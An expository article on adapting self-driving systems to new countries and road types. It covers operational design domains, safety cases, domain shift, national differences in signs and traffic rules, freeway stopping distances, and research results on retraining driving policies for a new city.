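# Moving self-driving systems to new countries and road types: adaptation, safety risks and approval

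## Operational design domains and what it means to change one

Self-driving systems use sensors, computers and software to steer a road vehicle and control its speed. Some do all of the driving, as in the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several American cities. Others, such as the one that the carmaker Tesla sells in its cars, need a human to supervise and be ready to take over at any moment. Developers build and test each system for certain places, roads, speeds and kinds of weather. These conditions are the system's operational design domain, or ODD. Many developers later want to go beyond it, either to sell in another country or to add motorways to a service that began on city streets. They then have to find out how much of the system still works in the new conditions and how much of their existing evidence about it still applies.

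### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016 from the engineers' association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to what the human and the machine each do in the "dynamic driving task". The edition that SAE publishes jointly with ISO, the international federation of standards bodies, is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. It defines the task as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task does not include choosing where to go or when.

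At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may brake briefly in an emergency. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. These two levels are driver assistance. The human supervises, which in SAE's usage means watching the system, correcting it and doing whatever it leaves undone. From Level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and is called an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 ADS still needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 ADS does not need this person, but works only within its ODD. A Level 5 ADS would have no limits on place or weather.

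A system's level depends on its design, regardless of how people use it. SAE (2021) points out that someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the task. This matters when a system moves to a new country, because the developer of a driver assistance system can rely, at least in principle, on a human who knows the local signs, while a robotaxi operator cannot. SAE also cautions that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in law. The level therefore defines who is supposed to be driving, but each country's statutes and courts determine liability.

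All this wording dates from April 2021. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an item on "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda of a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, so some of the definitions may soon change.

### What an ODD contains

SAE defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and things that must be present on or absent from the road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Driver assistance also has ODDs, and another of SAE's examples is an adaptive cruise control that works on freeways in fair weather.

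Two developers could describe the same streets in quite different words, which would make their ODDs hard to compare. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered 34503, provides a common set of headings in three groups: scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Take a robotaxi that may use only city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, and only in dry weather. Its ODD might begin like this:

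| Group | What belongs in it | The robotaxi's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed place: zones, road types, lanes, signs, junctions, road surface | One mapped district; streets with limits up to 35 mph; right-hand traffic |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, data connectivity | No rain or snow; day and night; mobile coverage |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 35 mph |

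Even this short example is ambiguous. Road surface is classified under scenery, separately from rainfall, so a ban on rainfall doesn't settle whether the car may drive on a street that is still wet an hour after a shower. "35 mph streets" could mean the speed limit, the car's own top speed or both, and the difference matters when the car has to cross a faster road.

ISO therefore asks for measurable boundaries. If a system can handle only light rain, its developer should state the limit as a figure, for instance less than 2.5 mm an hour. One condition can also depend on another, as when a vehicle may do 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. General terms include everything that falls under them unless the text excludes it, so a developer can claim a great deal with a short ODD. Naming a zone, for example, also includes any school streets and roadworks inside it.

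ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that sets standards for development tools, has drawn up a concept for OpenODD, a language for describing ODDs in a form that simulation software can read directly. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes will ever be exhaustive, but every attribute on the chosen list must fall clearly inside or outside the ODD. One use it foresees is comparing two versions of an ODD to find which test scenarios the change has added or removed. A developer expanding an ODD needs this comparison, though it covers only the attributes on the list.

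### The design and the world

An ODD specifies the conditions a system is designed to operate in. People often use the term to describe real-world conditions, but ASAM considers this a misuse and calls those conditions the operational domain. ISO further distinguishes the target operational domain, the conditions in which someone intends to deploy the system, from the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The robotaxi's target operational domain is a real city, so it includes occasional rain.

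ISO is inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target is larger. In one passage, it says the target is often larger, because no written ODD covers everything that a real place contains. A few lines later, it expects the ODD to be larger, because a system should be able to handle everything it finds where it operates. The larger ODD is best read as the goal and the larger target as the usual situation. ISO concludes that where the target goes beyond the ODD, the developer has to add measures to control the risk.

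### Leaving the ODD

The main such measure is to detect the edge of the ODD and respond in time. ISO expects an ADS to compare current conditions with its ODD as it drives, and to forecast a coming boundary early enough to act. It can then switch to a reduced mode, ask a human to take over or bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published by SAE, uses "fallback" to mean taking over or stopping, either when the vehicle exits the ODD or when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably. The level of automation determines who carries it out. With driver assistance, the driver resumes driving. A Level 3 ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in reserve takes over. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" unaided, which is a stable stop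 that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. The vehicle may halt in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or return to the depot. The remaining risk depends on the road. Halting in the lane may be tolerable on a 25 mph street but very dangerous on a motorway, so a fallback that was good enough in the old domain may be inadequate in the new one.

A brief lapse in the required conditions does not have to count as leaving the operational design domain. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature that requires clear lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving using its map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead, but if they stay faded for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

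These mechanisms work only for conditions that the ODD specifies and the vehicle can sense, such as rain. The vehicle can't sense a local traffic rule that isn't posted on a sign.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. The ODD defines that domain, so the safety case applies only within it.

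In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, if necessary by handing control to a human. A developer who cannot show this may have to restrict the conditions further. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* argues that the safety case is incomplete until it gives grounds to believe that the ADS will not leave its ODD at all. The UN forum for vehicle rules also took a safety-case approach in its first regulation for fully driverless systems, adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

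### Widening, relocation and drift

When people say that a system is "entering a new domain", they may mean any of three things.

The developer may be widening the ODD. For example, the robotaxi company replaces "dry weather" with "rain up to 2.5 mm an hour", or raises the 35 mph limit to 65 mph and allows its cars on freeways. Because the written ODD changes, engineers can see what is new and test for it.

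Relocation, meaning a move to a place with different rules, may barely change the text of an ODD. "City streets up to 35 mph, dry weather" describes parts of Phoenix and, with the speed converted to km/h, parts of Lyon. A careful author can record some of the change, because ISO's headings include the region, the side of the road on which traffic drives and the language on the signs. But both ISO and ASAM exclude behaviour from the ODD, so it doesn't cover how people drive in the new country. How other road users act, and how the vehicle should act, belongs to the scenario, which testers build by adding events and actions to part of the ODD.

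Conditions can also drift while the written ODD stays the same, for example when a city redesigns its junctions or rental scooters fill the cycle lanes. The evidence in the safety case then no longer quite matches the city where the vehicles drive, even though nobody at the company has decided to change anything.

### Two kinds of domain shift

Machine-learning researchers describe these changes more exactly. The source domain is the conditions in which a model was trained and proven, and the target domain is the conditions it is moving to. A domain shift is a difference between the two in what the system encounters or how it should respond.

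Let *x* stand for a scene as the vehicle's sensors and map present it, and *y* for the right response. Then p(*x*) is how often each scene turns up. The second quantity, p(*y*|*x*), is the probability that a given response is the right one once the scene is known. Together they determine the average error of a model *f*:

average error = Σₓ p(*x*) Σᵧ p(*y*|*x*) · loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)

The sums run over all scenes *x* and all responses *y*, and the loss measures how bad it is to do *f*(*x*) when *y* was right. Moving the system to a new country or road type can change how often each scene occurs, p(*x*), how likely each response is to be right in a given scene, p(*y*|*x*), or both.

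New scenery changes p(*x*), the distribution of inputs to the model. For example, a robotaxi from a city without trams might move to one where trams share the traffic lanes. The correct response to a tram ahead is the same in both cities, but the model had no trams to learn from and may handle them badly.

When a familiar scene calls for a different action, p(*y*|*x*) changes. In most of the United States, for example, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. At an identical junction in New York City, with the same gap in traffic, the driver must wait for green unless a sign allows the turn.

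An example with invented figures shows how the two compare. A model errs in 1 of every 1,000 familiar scenes and 1 of every 20 unfamiliar ones. At home, 1 percent of scenes are unfamiliar, so its overall error rate is about 0.15 percent. If the share of unfamiliar scenes rises to 20 percent, the error rate rises to about 1.1 percent. If the mix of scenes instead stays the same as at home, but the right action changes in 2 percent of scenes and the model keeps to the old one, the error rate exceeds 2 percent, even though the scenes look no stranger than at home.

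A change in p(*y*|*x*) is therefore harder to notice. Software that flags unusual inputs can flag an unfamiliar tram. But a red light is one of the most common sights in the training data, so the model's output will carry high confidence, and a check of current conditions against the ODD will find nothing wrong. Finding the error requires knowledge from outside the model, which can come from a local driver, a lawyer who has read the traffic code, or training examples that people labelled under the new rules.

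Which of the two shifts occurs depends partly on what *x* includes. If it includes the vehicle's location, then "red light in New York" is a new scene, and the problem becomes a shift in p(*x*). The developer can then tie the local rule to the location, but the location does not supply the rule. A model trained only on examples from Phoenix has no data showing that location matters at a red light, so it may still turn on red in New York.

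Widening an ODD within one city mostly changes p(*x*), while drift can change either quantity. Moving to another country usually changes both, so the number of unfamiliar scenes is a poor guide to how hard the move will be.

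## What differs between countries, sign systems and road types

A new country or road type can cause errors in any part of a driving system. Perception finds lanes, signs and road users in the sensor data. The map supplies information that engineers recorded in advance, such as lane directions and speed limits. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, and planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Some developers train a single network to do most of this, but distinguishing these functions still helps to locate a fault.

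It also matters whether anyone would notice the fault. Everyone on board notices if the car stops at a junction and stays there, but in a silent failure the car keeps driving smoothly while doing the wrong thing.

### Signs, signals and markings

Two models have shaped most of the world's road signs. One is the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, which was adopted in Vienna in 1968 and now has 75 parties. The other is the American *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, or MUTCD, on which Canada and Australia have largely based their signs. A typical Vienna warning sign is a triangle with a red border, while the American one is a yellow diamond. For a speed limit, Vienna countries put a number in a red ring, and the United States puts the words "SPEED LIMIT" and a number on a white rectangle. American signs generally use more words, so a system moving into or out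 of the United States also has to handle a change of language.

Countries in the same family can still use different signs. The convention long let each party choose between the triangle and the diamond, and between the octagonal stop sign and a round one with a red triangle inside. Chile chose the diamond. Bahrain, Cuba, Pakistan, San Marino and Senegal chose the round stop sign. An amended convention took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. It abolishes the round stop sign, according to the OpenStreetMap forum post *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*. Chile rejected the amendment, partly on safety grounds. The Netherlands also rejected it, but only because its constitutional procedure would take more than twelve months, according to its *Notification of Non-Acceptance*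 (2025) to the UN. Old signs will presumably stay up for years, so a car in Cuba will have to recognise both designs.

All these differences strike perception. Where a sign looks familiar but means something else, the error arises later, in the map or in planning.

Units are the simplest case. A red ring with "50" in it means 50 km/h in France but 50 mph (80 km/h) in Britain. A French system that kept its units in Britain would drive at 31 mph on a 50 mph road, and the reactions of drivers behind it would soon reveal the error. A British system in a French town would drive 30 km/h over the limit while assigning full confidence to its reading of the sign.

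Place-name signs can mislead in the same way. In much of Europe, a sign with a town's name also marks the start of the built-up area, where a lower speed limit applies even though no sign shows the number. Finland has told the United Nations that its place-name sign has no such meaning and that it marks built-up areas with a symbol instead. A system trained only in Finland could read a French town's name correctly but fail to slow down. Switzerland has reserved the right to let drivers overtake vehicles limited to 30 km/h, such as tractors, where a sign otherwise forbids overtaking. A system trained in Switzerland might therefore overtake illegally abroad, while a foreign system in Switzerland might stay behind a tractor unnecessarily but safely.

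Road markings also differ in meaning between countries. In the United States, a yellow line down the middle of the road separates opposing traffic. In Germany, yellow lines are temporary markings at roadworks, and they override the white ones. A system built for American roads could therefore mistake the next lane in a German roadworks zone for an oncoming one. The system's map is little help, because it shows the lanes as they were before the work began. Temporary signs cause similar problems when they contradict a permanent sign or a stored speed limit.

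Supplementary plates are small panels beneath a sign that restrict it to certain hours, vehicles or weather. A system that reads "80" on a German motorway but misses the plate limiting it to wet roads will slow down unnecessarily when the road is dry. If the system ignores the sign, nobody may notice the error until it rains.

### How a sign recogniser fails abroad

A typical sign recogniser works in three steps. A detector draws a box around anything in the camera image that looks like a sign. A classifier then uses the contents of the box to give each sign type on a fixed list a probability. Finally, the software uses the chosen type to work out what the sign requires, which vehicles and lane it applies to, and where it takes effect.

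Detection, classification and interpretation can each fail differently in a new country. If the detector doesn't respond to an unfamiliar shape, it draws no box, and the later steps have nothing to flag. The classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across its list of signs, so it still labels a sign that isn't on the list, sometimes with high confidence. Interpretation fails when the label is right but the system applies another country's rule.

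Researchers have mostly measured the middle step. In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) combined ten sign collections and kept 46 types common across them. They trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on the Chinese and Slovenian signs and tested it on the other eight collections. Its accuracy averaged 52 percent but was only 21 percent on American signs. The training data covered all 46 types, so the errors came from differences in design, not meaning. The team's own method averaged 77 percent and reached 54 percent on American signs. It starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and blends some of CLIP's original weights back in during training to preserve its general knowledge.

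When the team trained ResNet50 on Russian and American signs instead, its average rose to 65 percent. Much of that gain came from moving the difficult American collection out of the test and into the training data. The network did slightly worse than before on Iranian, Indian and Belgian signs.

Much broader training data seems to help a great deal. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled over a million images covering 454 sign types from around the world. They tested on ten collections, and before each test they retrained without that collection or any other images from its region. The exception was the worldwide collection in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019), drawn from 100,000 street images. It has no single region, so they could remove only the collection itself.

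| Model, after training on signs | Ordinary test | Average with the target held out | American signs, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.5% | 95.5% |

ResNet50's accuracy on American signs thus rose from 21 percent in one study to 91 percent in the other, without training on any signs from that region. The studies use different sign types and images, so the size of the increase is only a rough guide, but broader training data is the most likely reason for it. Training on signs was essential. Without further training, CLIP identified 6.6 percent of the signs, and adding descriptions of each sign's setting and rules raised this only to 9.7 percent. But CLIP dates from 2021, so this result is a poor guide to how well the newest vision models identify signs without such training.

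A model with 93.5 percent accuracy still misclassifies about one sign in 15. A moving car sees each sign in many frames, and combining the readings helps when blur or a passing lorry spoils some of them. It helps much less when the design is unfamiliar, because the model is likely to make the same mistake in every frame. Rare signs are another weak point. ResNet50 was 84 percent accurate on types with fewer than 40 test images. A sign that is rare at home, such as a tram warning, may be common in the new city.

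A system can compare each sign with a clean template image instead of using local photographs. *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) takes this approach and identifies the difference between the template and the real roadside sign as the main difficulty.

Interpreting road signs is hard even in a car's home market. Since 2024 the EU has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver the current limit. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2023) includes a catalogue of road signs, so carmakers know which signs to look for. Yet Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, found that the MG ZS showed the wrong limit one time in four, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

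EU rules measure speed-limit accuracy over the distance driven, while Thatcham checks each point where the limit changes, as the British website IOTA reports. A car that drives 10 km through ten changes of limit and shows the old limit for the first 100 m after each would be right for 90 percent of the distance but wrong at every change. The errors at the changes are more worrying for a system that sets its own speed, because a late reading at the edge of a village means the car enters it too fast.

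Some developers add text recognition so that their systems can read plates and unusual signs. Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, says its software can tell from the text whether a limit applies only during school hours. Euro NCAP (2025), the European safety-rating programme, is encouraging truck makers to build systems that recognise more conditional limits, and limits that no sign states outright. For cars, it is introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Three countries are a small sample of Europe, and in its truck protocol Euro NCAP describes its own test as a check on the manufacturer's evidence that does not support statistical conclusions about the whole continent.

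### Traffic rules

Many rules appear on no sign at all, so better perception does nothing to help with them.

| Rule | How it differs | Part it strikes | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Left in Britain, Japan and Singapore; right in most countries | Map, prediction, planning | Obvious on a marked road, less so on a lane with no centre line |
| Right turn on red | Legal after a stop in most of the US; in Germany, only where a green arrow allows it | Planning | Silent: a smooth but illegal turn |
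| Unmarked crossroads | German drivers give way to traffic from the right; Californians give way to whoever entered first, and to the right in a tie | Prediction, planning | Silent until a car comes from the right |
| Roundabouts | Clockwise where people drive on the left; circulating traffic usually has priority, but entering traffic does at the Arc de Triomphe in Paris | Prediction, planning | Hesitation is obvious; wrongly taking priority is silent until someone brakes |
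| Stopped school bus with flashing lights | US drivers must stop, in both directions on an undivided road; German drivers may pass at walking pace | Perception, planning | Silent: it looks like passing any parked bus |

When a self-driving system moves from a country that drives on the right to one that drives on the left, the nearest traffic at a junction comes from the other direction, the turn across oncoming cars is the right turn instead of the left, and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb looks the other way first. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) chose Boston and Singapore as a hard pair of cities to transfer between, partly for this reason. A driving model trained in Boston reached its goal in only 42 percent of Singapore scenarios.

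A traffic rule can be difficult to follow even for a system designed to follow it, as with the rule on stopping for school buses. The software must notice the flashing lights and the extended stop arm, work out whether a median divides the road, and then wait until the lights stop flashing. Waymo's robotaxis have sometimes failed to do this in American cities.

Like the rules on turning on red, the meaning of a flashing green light varies from place to place. In Ontario, it means that oncoming traffic still has a red light, so a car waiting at a junction can turn left. Austria has told the United Nations that in Austria it means the green phase is about to end. Oncoming drivers there will usually have the same flashing light, and some will speed up to get through. A car still following Ontario's rule would turn across their path.

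Perception has correctly detected the flashing green light here. Prediction may make matters worse if it assumes that the oncoming cars have a red light and will stop. The best remaining protection is a planner that also checks whether those cars are slowing down, but this leaves it only a second or two to react.

A flashing red light can cause the opposite failure, an unnecessarily long wait. The convention limits it to places such as level crossings and drawbridges, where drivers must wait until the flashing ends. Türkiye has reserved the right to use it on minor roads when traffic is light, with flashing amber on the main road. Drivers facing the red light there stop, give way and then go. A system designed only for the first meaning would wait at the junction until someone intervened. It would hold up traffic, but the developer would hear about the problem the same day.

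### How people drive and cross

Local habits are harder to find out than written rules, which anyone can look up. These habits mostly cause problems for prediction, and therefore for planning.

In *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024) looked for such habits in nuPlan, a public set of driving recordings from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They first measured the gap between the recording car and the vehicle in front, and found clear differences between cities. Boston's gaps, for example, were shorter on average than Pittsburgh's. The gaps also depend on who was driving the recording car, so they don't reflect local traffic alone.

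The team then fitted a simple car-following model to each city. The model has five settings, and a search picked the combination that best reproduced how the recorded vehicles had moved. Two of the settings determine how much room a driver wants when following another car at the same speed:

desired gap = minimum gap + headway time × speed

| City | Minimum gap | Headway time | Desired gap at 10 m/s (22 mph) |
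|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 6 m |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 16 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 17.5 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude from the minimum gaps that Boston and Las Vegas drivers tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The last column, which is derived from their settings, complicates this. Simulated Boston drivers stop closer to the car in front than Pittsburgh drivers do, but leave more than twice as much room when moving. The search chose all five settings together, so one can compensate for another. The fitted maximum braking for Las Vegas, 0.5 m/s², is far gentler than emergency braking. The cities do differ, but no single setting is enough to describe a city's drivers or call them "aggressive".

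Driving style also varies within a city, and the same driver may tailgate downtown and hang back on the highway. When the team grouped individual recordings by driving style, regardless of city, 16 groups worked better than four and also carried over better to a city the system had not seen. A developer entering a new city therefore needs more than a single profile for that city. Cities also differ in habits unrelated to the gaps between cars, such as double parking in Boston, which forces a car to decide whether the vehicle ahead is waiting or has been left there.

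Pedestrian behaviour also differs between countries. Misra (2018), in *How to help AVs adapt to driving norms around the world*, reports that 7 percent of people in Japan cross against a red light, compared with 67 percent in France. These figures indicate a large difference rather than exact rates, because they come from a short column by someone who ran a company in the field, and the shares must vary with the crossing and the time of day. If they are even roughly right, a car in France would meet someone crossing on red nearly ten times as often as a car in Japan, for the same number of people at the kerb.

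A system that underpredicts how often pedestrians step into the road will brake late and hard, which shows up in its logs. The opposite error is easier to miss. A car tuned in France to predict that every pedestrian will step out will keep slowing in Tokyo for people who are only waiting, and the drivers behind it may not expect it to brake.

### From city street to freeway

In some ways a freeway is easier than a city street. It has no traffic lights, few pedestrians and, as a rule, a barrier between the two directions. The difficulty is speed. The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

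stopping distance = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car going 25 mph (11.2 m/s) travels 5.6 m before it brakes and 10.4 m while braking, or 16 m in all. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), the two distances are 14.5 m and 70.4 m, or about 85 m. The speed is 2.6 times as high, but the stopping distance is more than five times as long, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

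Perception must therefore detect a stationary object, such as a fallen ladder, at least 85 m ahead, and in practice further, since 0.5 s leaves little time to be sure. Each extra half second adds 14.5 m at freeway speed. If the system misses the object, it gives no sign of the error until the car is too close to stop. Distance also makes the object harder to see. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, sends them out at fixed angles, so the number that hit an object falls with the square of its distance. The ladder returns about 1/28 as many points at 85 m as at 16 m. The number of camera pixels covering an object falls at the same rate, which also makes signs harder to recognize. When Zhao and colleagues tested their 2026 models on sign images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 87.7 percent.

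The car also has to detect vehicles far behind it, and how far depends on the country as much as the road type. Suppose it is doing 65 mph and needs 5 s to change lanes. In that time, a car approaching from behind at 80 mph on an American freeway gains 34 m, while one doing 200 km/h on a German autobahn without a speed limit gains about 130 m. Rear sensors that are adequate on the freeway may not detect the faster car on the autobahn before the lane change begins.

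Stopping in the lane is a poor fallback on a freeway because drivers behind need much more distance to stop. A human driver might need 1.5 s to react and, with the same braking as before, would then stop within 27 m from 25 mph but 114 m from 65 mph, counting the distance travelled while reacting. The driver may also not realise at first that the car ahead is standing still. A car that hits it at 65 mph carries almost seven times as much energy into the crash as one at 25 mph.

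A self-driving car on a freeway needs to be able to reach the shoulder or an exit after a failure. At 65 mph it travels 290 m in ten seconds, and throughout that distance it needs enough working sensors, steering and computing power to change lanes safely. Its map must also show whether there is a shoulder, as many bridges, tunnels and roadworks have none. A city service can do without much of the backup equipment this requires, so moving to freeways may require new hardware as well as new training data.

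Snow and ice lengthen all these distances. If packed snow limits braking to 2 m/s² and ice to 1 m/s², the figures become:

| Surface | Stopping from 25 mph | Stopping from 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 6 m/s² | 16 m | 85 m |
| Packed snow, 2 m/s² | 37 m | 226 m |
| Ice, 1 m/s² | 68 m | 437 m |

A car that can reliably spot debris 100 m ahead can drive at 65 mph on a dry road, but should do no more than about 43 mph on this snow and 30 mph on this ice. The planning software can apply these limits only if it has information about how slippery the road is. When snow hides lane lines and signs, the perception system can detect that they are missing. But a thin film of clear ice looks much like a wet road, and the car may not detect it until it brakes. Nordic authorities have raised icy roads among their objections to Tesla's driver assistance system.

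## How driving models transfer to a new place and how they are retrained

The quickest way to find out how well a driving model works in a new city is to test it unchanged, either in a simulation of the city or on its streets with a safety driver at the wheel. Engineers call this zero-shot transfer because the model has not been trained on data from the new city. If the model drives well, the developer avoids months of data collection. Otherwise, engineers can use its errors to identify what retraining has to fix. The result depends heavily on how the model was originally trained.

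### Learning by imitation

Many planning models learn by copying people. Engineers record human drivers and store, for each moment, what the car could observe, *o*, and what the driver did, *a*. The model, known as a policy, assigns a probability π(*a*|*o*) to every possible action. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimising:

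imitation loss = average of −log π(*a*|*o*) over the recordings

The training loss is the same whatever leads the policy to the correct action. Drivers in Boston keep right and follow the direction of the lane at the same time, so a policy that has learned to keep right fits the Boston recordings as well as one that has learned to follow the lane. But the policy that keeps right would drive on the wrong side in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

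Imitation also teaches a policy little about correcting its own mistakes. Competent drivers rarely drift towards a kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Once a small error makes the car drift, the next error is likely to be larger. Small errors are more common on unfamiliar streets.

Wang and colleagues' Boston policy reached its goal in only 42 percent of Singapore scenarios. In simulation, two oncoming cars running this policy on one Singapore street each drifted to their own right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. On another street, with narrow lanes, two cars ran off the road.

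But the 42 percent figure overstates the cost of the move, because the policy was weak at home too:

| Policy, trained by imitation | At home | In the other city | In the other city, map mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% in Singapore | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% in Boston | 38.2% |

Each policy had learned from 3,200 nine-second scenarios, or eight hours of traffic. In the new city, the Boston policy's performance fell by about 14 percentage points and the Singapore policy's by about 19. Mirroring the new city's map, so that traffic kept to the familiar side, recovered less than two points. The side of the road is therefore only part of the difficulty. Lane widths and junction layouts still differ after mirroring.

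### Practising on the new city's map

To adapt the Boston policy, Wang and colleagues developed a method called NOMAD. It needs a lane-level map of the target city, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, but no recordings to imitate. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the starting policy, π⁰, by imitation in Boston.
2. A program takes a piece of the Singapore map and places cars on its lanes. It gives each car a starting speed and a goal further along the road. Eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of map make 25,600 in all.
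3. One policy drives every car in the scene. This is self-play: the policy practises among copies of itself, so the surrounding traffic reacts to what each car does.
4. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
5. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more points while staying close to π⁰. The cycle then repeats, for a billion steps of experience in total.

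The algorithm in the last step maximises this objective:

objective = E[min(*r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2)·*A*)] − λ · E[(1/*H*) Σₜ D(π⁰(·|*o*ₜ) ‖ π(·|*o*ₜ))]

The part before the minus sign comes from a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. E means an average over the experience from self-play. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result from the same situation. The ratio *r* is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the version that gathered the experience. The algorithm raises *r* for actions that turned out better than usual and lowers it for those that turned out worse. The clip removes any benefit from raising *r* above 1.2 or lowering it below 0.8, so that one batch of experience can't change the policy too much.

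The part after the minus sign penalises departures from the Boston policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π⁰ ‖ π) = Σₐ π⁰(*a*|*o*) · log(π⁰(*a*|*o*) / π(*a*|*o*))

The objective averages the divergence over the *H* steps of a scene (here 90) and weights it by λ (here 0.08). Suppose π⁰ gives a probability of 0.9 to steering right and 0.1 to steering left. If the new policy gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.37. If it gives 0.1 to right and 0.9 to left, the divergence is 1.76, and it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of steering right approaches zero. The new policy can still depart from a Boston habit, but only where this increases the reward enough. Raising λ makes the driving more human-like, but fewer cars reach their goals.

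The adapted policy reached its goal in over 90 percent of Singapore scenarios. Its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. This score compares nine features of the simulated driving, such as speed and distance from the road edge, with recordings of local drivers. The recorded drivers score 0.858.

| Policy, tested in Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | 42% | 0.679 |
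| Imitation in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of the best versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore from scratch | 99% | about 0.65–0.70 |

NOMAD also beat the policy trained to imitate Singapore drivers, so part of its gain must come from extra practice at driving in general. To separate this from adaptation to the city, the team trained a policy through self-play in Boston only and tested it in Singapore. It did better than plain imitation but much worse than NOMAD, so the local map does matter. Adding 3,200 recordings of Singapore drivers to self-play in Singapore improved the results only modestly.

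Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, as off-road failures fell from 36 to 0.9 percent of attempts. The part of the realism score covering speed, acceleration and turning worsened from about 0.51 to 0.42.

These figures do not show that the policy drives safely. Success means only that a car came within 2 m of its goal in nine seconds, and the simulator lets a car drive on after a collision. The median test scene has three vehicles, and the test scenes come from the same streets as the training maps. The policy receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, not from camera images, so the experiment does not test whether cameras would recognise a Singaporean sign. The reward contains no traffic rules apart from the map's lane directions, which affect only where a car's goal lies, so training does not reward the policy for stopping at a red light.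 Wang and colleagues present NOMAD as a cheaper way to adapt a policy and say that real-world use would need further validation.

### A policy that needed no local practice

Another team got a policy to drive in Singapore without training it on the city's map. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained policies entirely by self-play, with no human examples. They varied each car's size, steering response and acceleration between episodes, and added parked cars, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians to the scenes.

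They then tested policies from five training sources on maps from several places. The policy trained only on American cities, where all traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and the policy whose training also included Singapore scored 0.748. Each score is an average over only about 100 scenarios, so a gap of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful. The realism score also doesn't directly measure driving on the wrong side, but a separate safety score does. Singapore's average safety score across the five policies was 0.833, among the highest of any place tested.

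The contrast with the Boston policy comes partly from what each team measured. Wu and colleagues did not report how many cars reached their goals in Singapore, the measure on which the Boston policy did badly. That policy's realism score was only 0.022 below that of the policy trained on Singapore's drivers. The two teams also calculated realism under different conditions, so 0.747 in one study can't be ranked against 0.765 in the other.

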